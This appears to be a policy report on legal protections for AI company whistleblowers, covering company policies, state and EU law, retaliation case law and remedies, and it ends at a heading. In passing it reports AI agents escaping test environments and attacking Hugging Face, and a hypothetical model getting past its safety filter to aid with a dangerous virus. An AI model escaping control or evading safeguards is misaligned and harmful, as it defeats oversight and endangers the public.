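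| Anthropic | Staff and apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the officer is accused | Yes | Yes, for the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Google's employees and extended workforce | Google's general reporting channels | At least for accounting complaints, as federal law requires | Yes, according to the Future of Life Institute |
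| Meta | No full policy published by January 2026 | No full policy published by January 2026 | At least for accounting complaints, as federal law requires | Yes, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft | Employees | Microsoft's general reporting channels | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Employees only, as of July 2025 | Not public | Not public | The Future of Life Institute gave no credit for this |

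The entries on accounting reflect the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. The Act does not require them to accept anonymous complaints about a dangerous model.

### Independent assessments and the campaign for publication

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored companies' protections for reports specifically about AI safety. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, Google DeepMind 9, Meta 8, OpenAI 6 and xAI 0. The index did not cover Microsoft. Its evidence included companies' survey answers, which may explain why Google DeepMind and Meta outscored OpenAI despite publishing less. An employee deciding whether to trust a channel can't rely on a survey answer the way they can rely on a written policy.

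The Institute judged the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. She faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case did not concern the safety of an AI model, but it might still discourage employees from raising safety concerns.

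AIWI considered OpenAI's January 2026 policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier company. OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. One was to reduce the role of the legal team, which had run the reporting channels under the 2024 policy. However, the new policy did not explicitly commit OpenAI to several things that California requires, including monthly updates throughout an investigation, quarterly reports to directors and a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do these things in practice.

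AIWI also found no way to appeal against the outcome of a review. Every company scored zero on appeals in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). If the compliance team dismisses an employee's concern a week before launch, the employee has no formal way to challenge that decision inside the company, though nothing prevents them from approaching a board member directly.

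A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. OpenAI bans retaliation against employees who report in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so the ban covers far more than catastrophic risks. But AIWI warns that such policies usually create no legal rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment contracts let the company dismiss staff at will. An employee who reports a smaller danger may therefore have no protection except the company's promise.

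In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 individuals and organisations signed up. It also asked for figures on how whistleblowing channels work in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation. These figures would be more informative than the policies. For example, if a channel received no reports during a year of rushed launches, that would suggest staff did not know about it or did not trust it.

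OpenAI had published its first policy in October 2024, before the campaign, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI credited Anthropic with acting without regulatory pressure, which seems generous, because California's rule took effect about two weeks later. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that another company, which it did not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

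### Should employees have to report internally first?

Colleagues can often act on a warning faster than a government can. An engineer who knows the model might reproduce a tester's result in an afternoon, while an official would first need access to the system and someone to explain it. If the tester has made a mistake, a colleague can find it before anyone delays a launch. Internal reports also keep trade secrets and details of dangerous weaknesses within the company. OpenAI also argues that safety concerns need a lot of context and are often best discussed in ordinary meetings.

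AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. But it also says that 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented involved people who had reported internally.

The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would face retaliation about six times as often as those who did not, but the true ratio could be much lower. Some people may also have gone to the regulator only because their employer had already punished them. Part of the difference exists because an employer can't retaliate for a confidential tip it never hears about.

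A duty to report internally first would make this risk unavoidable. The report would warn the people accused, who could delete messages, rewrite a test summary or restrict access to the logs. The duty would also help an executive who wanted to launch before anyone outside could object. If the tester had to wait 30 days for an internal answer, they could not warn the state until 1 November, 12 days after release. By then, a model with public weights could not be withdrawn.

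Lawmakers can encourage internal reporting without requiring it. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, member states must encourage employees to use internal channels when the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. The directive also restricts who may learn a whistleblower's identity, which makes the internal route safer. OpenAI's terms for EU staff include an explicit consent rule for disclosing a whistleblower's identity, but its general policy does not.

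California and Illinois protect covered employees whether they report to a manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, or directly to the state. A tester with 18 days until launch can report to both the company and the state on the same day. The company then has a chance to fix the filter, but the tester doesn't have to trust the company to do so.

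## Reporting to governments and what they can do about a release

A company can investigate an internal warning, reject it and launch on schedule, so an employee may want to tell someone with authority over the company. Each whistleblower law protects reports only to certain recipients. Most of these recipients can act against a company that breaks the law, but few can stop it from legally releasing a dangerous model.

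### Who may receive a protected report

| Law | Outside recipients | Press |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| Illinois, AI clauses | The state emergency management agency, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| New York, section 740 | Any public body, including Congress | Not protected |
| Federal contractor laws | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement and others | Not protected |
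| S. 1792 (proposed) | Federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | National authorities and EU bodies, including the European Commission's AI Office | Protected on conditions |
| United Kingdom | Regulators on an official list | Protected on stricter conditions |

California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of AI incidents, but the California Legislature did not list it as a recipient for covered employees' reports. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation to any government agency, including the Office, but an employee who tells the Office about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. Illinois avoided this problem by naming its own emergency agency as a recipient.

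Covered employees in both states can also use their attorney general's hotline. In California, the attorney general's staff must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Neither state defines "a federal authority". The phrase clearly includes agencies such as the FBI, but a company could argue that it doesn't include a senator's office. S. 1792 would settle the question by naming Congress. Many employees of federal contractors can already tell Congress about a substantial and specific danger.

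Unlike California and Illinois, New York requires employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before reporting to a public body. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger to the public.

In the EU, an employee can report directly to the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes the office's whistleblower tool as a secure, confidential channel for people who work with those providers. The public and companies that build on the models have separate complaint forms. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report to an EU body on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

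### When an employee can go to the press

The directive protects employees who disclose a breach publicly in three situations. The first is when they have already reported it to an authority that did not take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. The second is when they reasonably believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. The third is when they reasonably believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation.

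Three months is too long to wait when a launch is two weeks away, so an AI employee would usually base their case on the danger of the release. That case is stronger if the company plans to publish the model's weights than if it will run the model on its own servers, where it can switch the model off.

British law also allows some disclosures to journalists, but the worker must not act for personal gain and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must usually have raised the matter before, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

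### What the states can do

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. California's attorney general must ask a court to impose the fines. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

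The attorney general's older powers are more useful. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. An employee who knew about the others could have told the state before the subpoena.

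The state decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office instead sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

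The court orders that Bonta wants would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each user OpenAI misled as a violation.

The nuisance claim matters most for releases that break no safety law, because a nuisance can exist without a breach of any other statute. But this case followed an actual attack, and a judge would want strong evidence before stopping a launch to prevent possible harm.

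Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its attorney general can also use the state's consumer fraud law to demand documents and seek an injunction against deceptive practices. Neither power lets the state block a model simply because it is dangerous.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission can act without going to court first. Gao reports that since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and fine the provider. The Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

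Some of these powers do not depend on a breach. Under the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation supports a serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The main penalty for refusing to comply is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

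A fine of that size could change the decision in the earlier worked example, where the company was $200 million better off releasing its model than waiting. If the company's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, so a one-in-three chance of paying it would cancel the gain.

The Office's size may be a bigger constraint than its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. An insider's report could have reached the Office earlier.

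| Recipient | Demand documents | Fines | Court orders | Block or withdraw a model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Yes | Through a court | Yes, under general laws | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No clear power | No | No clear power | No |
| Illinois attorney general | Yes, under consumer law | Through a court | Yes, under consumer law | No |
| Illinois emergency agency | Redacted audit reports, from 2028 | $1,000 a day for a missing or false company filing | No clear power | No |
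| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes, in the EU |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Mainly for breaches of its rules and orders | Yes, over unfair or deceptive practices | No |
| US Congress | Yes, by committee subpoena | No | To enforce a subpoena | Only by passing a law |

### What US federal agencies can do

By early December 2026, Congress had not given any federal agency the power to approve, delay or withdraw a frontier model because it threatens public health or national security. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Employees in California and Illinois have legal protection when they report such a risk to a federal agency, but the agency may therefore have no power to act on it.

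Federal agencies can enforce more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The Justice Department could try to prosecute a company that recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. Listed companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. However, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour has not harmed consumers, affected investors or exposed data.

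The FTC is probably the most useful of these agencies before a launch, because it can act on a misleading safety claim before anyone is hurt. But the company could correct the claim and release the same model.

Public health law gives the federal government little power to block a release. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention can make rules to stop diseases spreading between states, but the Supreme Court read that power narrowly in 2021 when it ended the agency's ban on evictions. A court would probably not let the agency use that power to block software. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment, which leaves out most general-purpose models.

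National security agencies have more options, though none was designed for this purpose. The Commerce Department can require licences to export sensitive technology, which could stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad but not from releasing a model to American customers. The armed forces can also refuse to buy a model, but other customers could still use it.

Congress could change this by passing the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend models. Merken and Scarcella also describe a Senate proposal that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions.

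### One report in three places

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to launch a model on 15 March 2027. On 1 March, its biology testers have an unresolved result. In some trials, the model got past its safety filter and gave a novice expert-level help with a dangerous virus. The team cannot finish a retest before the launch. Testers in San Francisco, Chicago and Dublin all have reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic, and they report it to the authorities where they work.

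The San Francisco tester writes to the attorney general. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general's staff to reply, investigate or decide anything. They may forward the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The company does not have to report the test result to the state, because nobody has been hurt and the result is therefore not a critical safety incident. The company's next deadline is launch day, when it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

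If the company's framework promises to resolve such results before release, launching on 15 March would break the law. Until then, the company could say it still intends to keep the promise. California's unfair competition law allows injunctions against a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the attorney general could ask for an emergency order before the launch, but would have to act unusually fast. In the OpenAI case, 47 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit. At that pace, a subpoena served on 1 March would lead to a lawsuit on 17 April, 33 days after the launch.

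If the framework contains no such promise and the company describes the result honestly, the release may not violate SB 53. The attorney general would then probably have to persuade a judge that the launch was a public nuisance. In both cases, the company can launch in California on 15 March unless a court orders it not to.

The Chicago tester can write to the emergency agency, the attorney general or both, and neither has a deadline to respond. The framework duty starts in 2028, so breaking a promise in the framework in March 2027 would not by itself violate the Illinois Act. A misleading statement about the risk could.

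The Illinois General Assembly forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. A company that does so faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's risks. If the filing is in order, the company can release the model in Illinois.

The Dublin tester reports through the AI Office's tool. A national authority would normally have until 8 March to acknowledge the report and until 1 June to explain what it had done. The directive does not set these deadlines for the AI Office.

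The Commission includes biological incidents among the systemic risks that the AI Act covers, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). The Office can therefore demand the test logs and evaluate the model even if it has no proof of a breach. If the company has signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, it has promised not to release a model until it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and the Office can ask how the company reached that judgement.

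The company can launch in the EU on 15 March unless the Commission restricts the model first. Two weeks is very little time for a small team to evaluate a model and justify a restriction. The Commission could more realistically request the logs, which would show executives that a regulator knew about the result and might persuade them to wait. Even if the Commission restricted the model, the company could still release it in the United States.

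### Keeping reports confidential

California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before forwarding a report. The Office of Emergency Services must also ensure that only staff who need to see companies' assessments of risks from internal use of their models can access them. SB 53 does not similarly restrict access to employees' reports held by the attorney general.

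Illinois made a mistake in its equivalent exemption, which covers employee reports "made under Section 30". The whistleblower clauses are in Section 20, while Section 30 covers the Act's relationship to other laws and doesn't provide for any reports. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but Illinois courts read exemptions from the records law narrowly, so a rival or journalist could argue that the reports are public. The state's general exemptions for trade secrets and investigations might still protect some of the contents. An employee can help by marking technical passages as confidential, and the legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

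Illinois also lets officials forward companies' incident reports to the federal government, but does not mention employees' reports. California expressly allows officials to forward both. The Illinois agency may therefore be less certain that it can pass on an employee's report about national security.

Under the EU's whistleblower directive, authorities generally need a whistleblower's explicit consent to reveal their identity to anyone beyond the staff who handle reports. The main exception is when the law requires disclosure and it is necessary and proportionate, for instance in a court case. The directive also allows whistleblowers to disclose trade secrets in reports that meet its conditions.

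Employees who handle classified information need a different route. They can generally take a serious concern to the relevant agency's inspector general or, under special procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. A state hotline is not authorised to receive classified information, even if the employee reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic.

Biological details can be dangerous even if they aren't classified. A tester can report how often the model helped with a particular step without including its answers. The tester can also identify where the logs are and who has seen them, so officials can arrange for a specialist to read them securely. The EU directive encourages this restraint because it generally excuses whistleblowers for breaking secrecy rules only if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation.

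### Could a report help rivals or foreign states?

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. A description of a failed safeguard could help criminals exploit it, and a rival could learn from test results which methods work. Foreign hackers target state agencies, and California may forward a report to several other offices, where it could also be stolen.

However, companies already have to send governments similar material. Large developers must regularly give California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the state can protect those summaries, it should be able to protect an employee's account of a failed test. An employee's report can also be useful without including weights or source code.

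Silence can also help foreign states, because a foreign intelligence service may discover that a company's weights are poorly protected before any American official does. A confidential report gives the government a chance to have the weakness fixed. An employee who has no safe official channel may instead talk to a journalist, who has no legal duty to protect trade secrets or dangerous details.

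The fear of leaks is most justified when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use immediately. That risk is a good reason to receive such reports through encrypted channels, keep few copies and train the staff who handle them. It doesn't justify letting a company punish the employee, because the threat of punishment doesn't fix the weakness.

### What California has built since January 2026

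California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened an online portal within its Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially, and developers can submit their summaries of risks from internal use. There is no separate form for employees who want to warn of a danger before an incident happens. They can instead contact the attorney general through the hotline or in writing.

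The state has also begun to recruit people who understand the technology. Michael Chen, who co-wrote a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Two other contributors to the study have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the state for experts.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The study lists how officials sort incoming information about incidents among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that the state needs to become better at evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The same weaknesses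 would affect an employee's report. For example, the attorney general's staff would need someone who could tell whether a failed biology test matters before they could act on it.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports, which will give the public some evidence of how the channel works. It will leave out reports from other staff and any that the attorney general has not reviewed, so a low figure could mean that employees sent few reports or that officials left many unread. Illinois has no equivalent duty. Its first annual report, due by 1 January 2029, will cover incidents but need not include employees' warnings.

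Some of California's current difficulty dates from 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Wiener. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. Under the bill, an employee with a worrying test result could have reported a planned violation of law. Pho reported in September 2026 that Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original version.

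Newsom has since moved closer to that position. In November 2026, he released recommendations for mandatory state safety standards, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the recommendations as a response to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

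The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

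The shutdown power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it might not help an employee who wants to stop a launch. Mandatory standards could help more. If a standard required developers to resolve dangerous biology results before release, the tester in San Francisco could report that the company was about to break the law, and the attorney general could ask a judge to block the release.

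## How retaliation is proved and what it costs the employer

Officials may take months to act on a warning, and in the meantime the employer may identify and dismiss the employee who sent it. The ban on retaliation rarely prevents this. It mostly gives the employee a legal claim afterwards, which they usually have to bring and prove.

### The steps of a claim

In an earlier example, a biology tester in San Francisco reported a failing safety filter on 2 October, 18 days before launch. Suppose the company dismisses the tester on 30 October, citing missed deadlines.

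The tester must first show that the law protected the report. This is harder for safety staff because reporting bad results is part of their work, and a company may say they were only doing their jobs. California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5, rules out that argument by protecting reports of violations "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", according to the text on FindLaw. SB 53's retaliation section, 1107.1, has no such sentence, but it doesn't exclude routine reports either.

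Next, the tester must show that the company knew about the report. Anonymity makes this harder, because managers who don't know who complained can't punish that person for it. Section 1102.5 also covers retaliation by an employer who only believes that an employee has reported something or may do so. Section 1107.1, also on FindLaw, bans retaliation "for disclosing" information and doesn't mention mistaken suspicion. A tester wrongly blamed for an anonymous warning about a danger that broke no law might therefore have no claim under SB 53.

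The tester must then identify a harmful act. Dismissal qualifies, but a company could also take away the tester's access to the model or stop inviting them to launch meetings. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which amended the state's Whistleblower Act, an employer's action is serious enough to qualify if it could dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting.

The hardest step is usually connecting the report to the dismissal. In California, the tester must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor". Useful evidence would include a manager's angry message, a good performance review from September, or colleagues who missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs. Timing helps too. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes a presumption of retaliation when an employer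 acts within 90 days of certain protected activity. The presumption covers reports under section 1102.5, but SB 53's section doesn't include it. The tester, dismissed after 28 days, would therefore benefit from having reported a violation as well as a danger.

If the tester succeeds, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway, for legitimate reasons. California judges tell juries that this means "highly probable", a higher standard than the tester had to meet. A written warning from August about deadlines would help the company, but a file of complaints that managers began on 3 October would not.

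### What *Lawson* and *Murray* decided

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He complained twice to an anonymous hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Some months later, it dismissed him for failing to meet performance goals.

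Lawson had often missed his sales targets, so PPG had a plausible reason to dismiss him. A federal trial judge ruled for the company because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the judge had used the wrong test. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, an employee can meet the initial burden by showing that retaliation contributed to the decision, even if the employer's stated reason was also genuine. The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the employee's report. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

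SB 53 uses almost the same words as section 1102.6, so courts will probably apply *Lawson* to employees of AI companies. This matters because few people have spotless records, so a company looking for a reason to dismiss someone can often find one.

The leading federal case concerns Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports on mortgage-backed securities. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him despite a recent strong review. UBS dismissed Murray, and he sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower doesn't have to prove "retaliatory intent", which it took to mean something like hostility. An executive who dismisses a tester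 to keep a launch on schedule can therefore be retaliating even without any ill will toward the tester.

In *Lawson*, by contrast, Justice Kruger wrote that California does require proof of retaliatory intent. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because she asked whether the employer had a retaliatory reason, not whether it disliked the employee. A company could still quote her statement about intent to argue for a stricter test in California.

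In February 2025, the federal appeals court in Manhattan threw out Murray's verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The appeals court said his report must have actually caused or helped cause the dismissal, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Murray asked the Supreme Court to adopt a broader reading, but it declined to hear the case that November, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

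In *Lawson*, Kruger had quoted with apparent approval a definition much like the rejected one, so a California employee may win on evidence that would fail in a federal court in New York. S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill before the U.S. Congress, uses the federal burden of proof, so the same disagreement would apply to it. The bill expressly applies that burden only to complaints at the Labor Department and doesn't say which burden applies if a case moves to court. Judges would probably use the same one, but Congress could settle this with a sentence like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley.

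### The route through Illinois's older law

The AI Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026 bans retaliation but doesn't let employees sue under it. The Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, but no fine for retaliation.

The employee must sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. The AI law adds a clause to that act on reporting violations of the AI law "in good faith", but the clause doesn't specify who must receive the report. An employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to an outside evaluator or even a journalist, though a company would reply that the legislature didn't intend to go so far beyond the recipients it named in the AI law.

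Illinois also differs on the burden of proof, with no rule requiring clear and convincing evidence from the employer. The employer has a defence if it acted "solely upon grounds other than" the employee's use of their rights. As worded, this defence fails if the report played any part in the decision. A California employer in the same position could still avoid liability by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

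Illinois also lets its attorney general investigate retaliation, issue subpoenas and sue on an employee's behalf, which could help someone who can't afford a long case. Violating the state's Whistleblower Act is a misdemeanour, so retaliation can in principle lead to a criminal charge.

### Remedies under the three laws

| | California | Illinois | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a claim starts | State court or the Labor Commissioner | Court | Labor Department, then federal court if it makes no final decision in 180 days |
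| Employer's defence | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | It acted solely for other reasons | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| Return to the job | A court may order it | Yes, with seniority | Yes, with seniority |
| Lost pay | As damages | Yes, with limited interest | Twice the amount, with interest |
| Employee's legal fees | A court may award them | Yes, if reasonable | Yes, if reasonable |
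| Fixed payments to the employee | Up to $10,000 | A $10,000 penalty and up to $10,000 in liquidated damages | None |

When an employee reports a danger but no violation, damages in California are less certain than the table suggests. Kruger noted that employees can sue for damages under section 1102.5, but SB 53's section mentions only legal fees and court orders. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, covered employees can seek damages under SB 53 as well. That is probably right, since a right to sue would otherwise be of little use to someone who had already found another job. The $10,000 penalty is less likely to apply, because the statute attaches it to violations of section 1102.5.

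The fastest remedy may matter more to a release decision than the largest one. A covered employee in California can ask a judge for a temporary order as soon as they show reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If the company dismissed the tester before launch, the order might return them to work in time to finish the tests. However, it would not delay the launch or prevent the company from disciplining the tester for something unrelated.

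S. 1792 could also return people to work quickly. It uses the Labor Department procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, which lets the department order an employer to take a worker back while the case continues. That law gives workers only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill separately sets deadlines of several years for going to court, so an employee who noticed only those could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

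### What a winning employee gets back

Suppose a company pays an employee $400,000 a year in cash. The employee also has $2 million in unvested shares, which they will own only if they stay. A quarter vest each year. The company unlawfully dismisses the employee, who sues six months later, finds no other work and wins two years after the dismissal. The share price doesn't change.

By then, the employee has lost $800,000 in pay and $1 million in shares that would have vested. The other $1 million would have vested over the following two years.

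| | California | Illinois | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | $800,000 | $800,000 | $1.6 million |
| Fixed payments | Up to $10,000 | Up to $20,000 | None |
| Interest in the statute | None stated | About $10,000 | Yes, at a rate the bill doesn't state |
| Total without equity | $810,000 | $830,000 | $1.6 million plus interest |
| Total with the $1 million in equity | $1.81 million | $1.83 million | $2.6 million plus interest, or $3.6 million if equity counts as back pay |

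The Illinois interest is low because the Illinois General Assembly's *Damages and penalties for the employee* sets a rate of 9% but apparently stops the interest 90 days after the employee files the complaint. Interest for the full two years would come to about $72,000.

Equity makes the biggest difference to how much the employee recovers, and none of the three laws mentions it. Without it, the employee in California would recover less than half of the $1.8 million lost so far. The employee's best argument is that the shares were part of the pay and would have vested if not for the unlawful dismissal. The Illinois law supports this argument because it provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". S. 1792 provides for compensatory damages, and California damages can include lost benefits. The company might answer that the employee could have resigned before the shares vested,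 or that nobody can put a reliable price on shares that don't trade publicly.

The date a court uses to value the shares could matter as much as whether it includes them in the award. If the shares that should have vested were worth $1 million at dismissal and the company's value doubled during the case, a court that used the earlier price would leave the employee $1 million short.

The remaining $1 million depends on whether the employee returns to the job. One who returns with the same seniority could go on earning the shares. One who doesn't would have to ask for compensation for future losses, which Illinois calls front pay. But few people want to go back to managers they have just beaten in court, and a company may have good reason to worry about how the team would work together.

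### Delay, legal fees and a small industry

A case that the employer fights to the end is likely to take more than two years. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, and he won at trial in 2017, according to Claims Journal (2022). *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the appeals court overturned that verdict twice and that a federal judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026. Murray still had no final judgment fourteen years after losing his job. Many employees settle much earlier for less than they lost, because they need the money.

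Legal fees can exceed the damages. The law firm Miller Nash breaks down Murray's original award into $653,300 in back pay, $250,000 for non-economic harm such as distress, and about $1.77 million for legal fees and costs. Murray lost the whole award when the verdict was thrown out. The three AI laws make an employer pay fees only if the employee wins, so anyone who sues must either pay the bills in the meantime or find a lawyer willing to wait for payment. Even an employee who wins may not recover all the fees. If the lawyers charge $750,000 and the judge considers $600,000 reasonable, the employee owes the other $150,000.

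Damage to the employee's career is the hardest loss to measure. Few companies train frontier models, and their managers often know each other. Illinois forbids an employer to intentionally interfere with a former employee's job search, but a rival may quietly decide not to hire someone who has sued. If the employee in the example took a job outside the industry at $250,000 a year, they would lose $150,000 a year in pay alone. Courts usually subtract the new salary from lost pay and may be reluctant to award the difference for more than a few years. Two years away from the newest models can also leave a specialist's knowledge out of date, and money can't restore it.

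### Is the cost high enough to deter a company?

The Institute for Law & AI calls California's $10,000 penalty meagre, which seems fair because a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 11 minutes. The Institute expects lawsuits to deter companies more than the penalty does.

Damages are larger but still small compared with the value of a launch. In the earlier example, the company was $200 million better off releasing its model than waiting. Under S. 1792, the most generous of the three laws, the dismissed employee might receive $3.6 million plus $600,000 in legal fees, about 2% of that gain. If dismissing one tester kept several others quiet, a company that considered only money could treat the damages as a minor expense.

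Companies have other reasons to avoid these cases. An employee's lawyers can demand internal messages about the dismissal, and those messages may show what executives knew about the model. Other staff may leave, and the attorney general may investigate. A California employee can also add a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal, which allows punitive damages if managers acted with malice or fraud. These risks are harder to estimate than two years' salary, and they probably worry a large developer most.

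### The January dismissal at OpenAI

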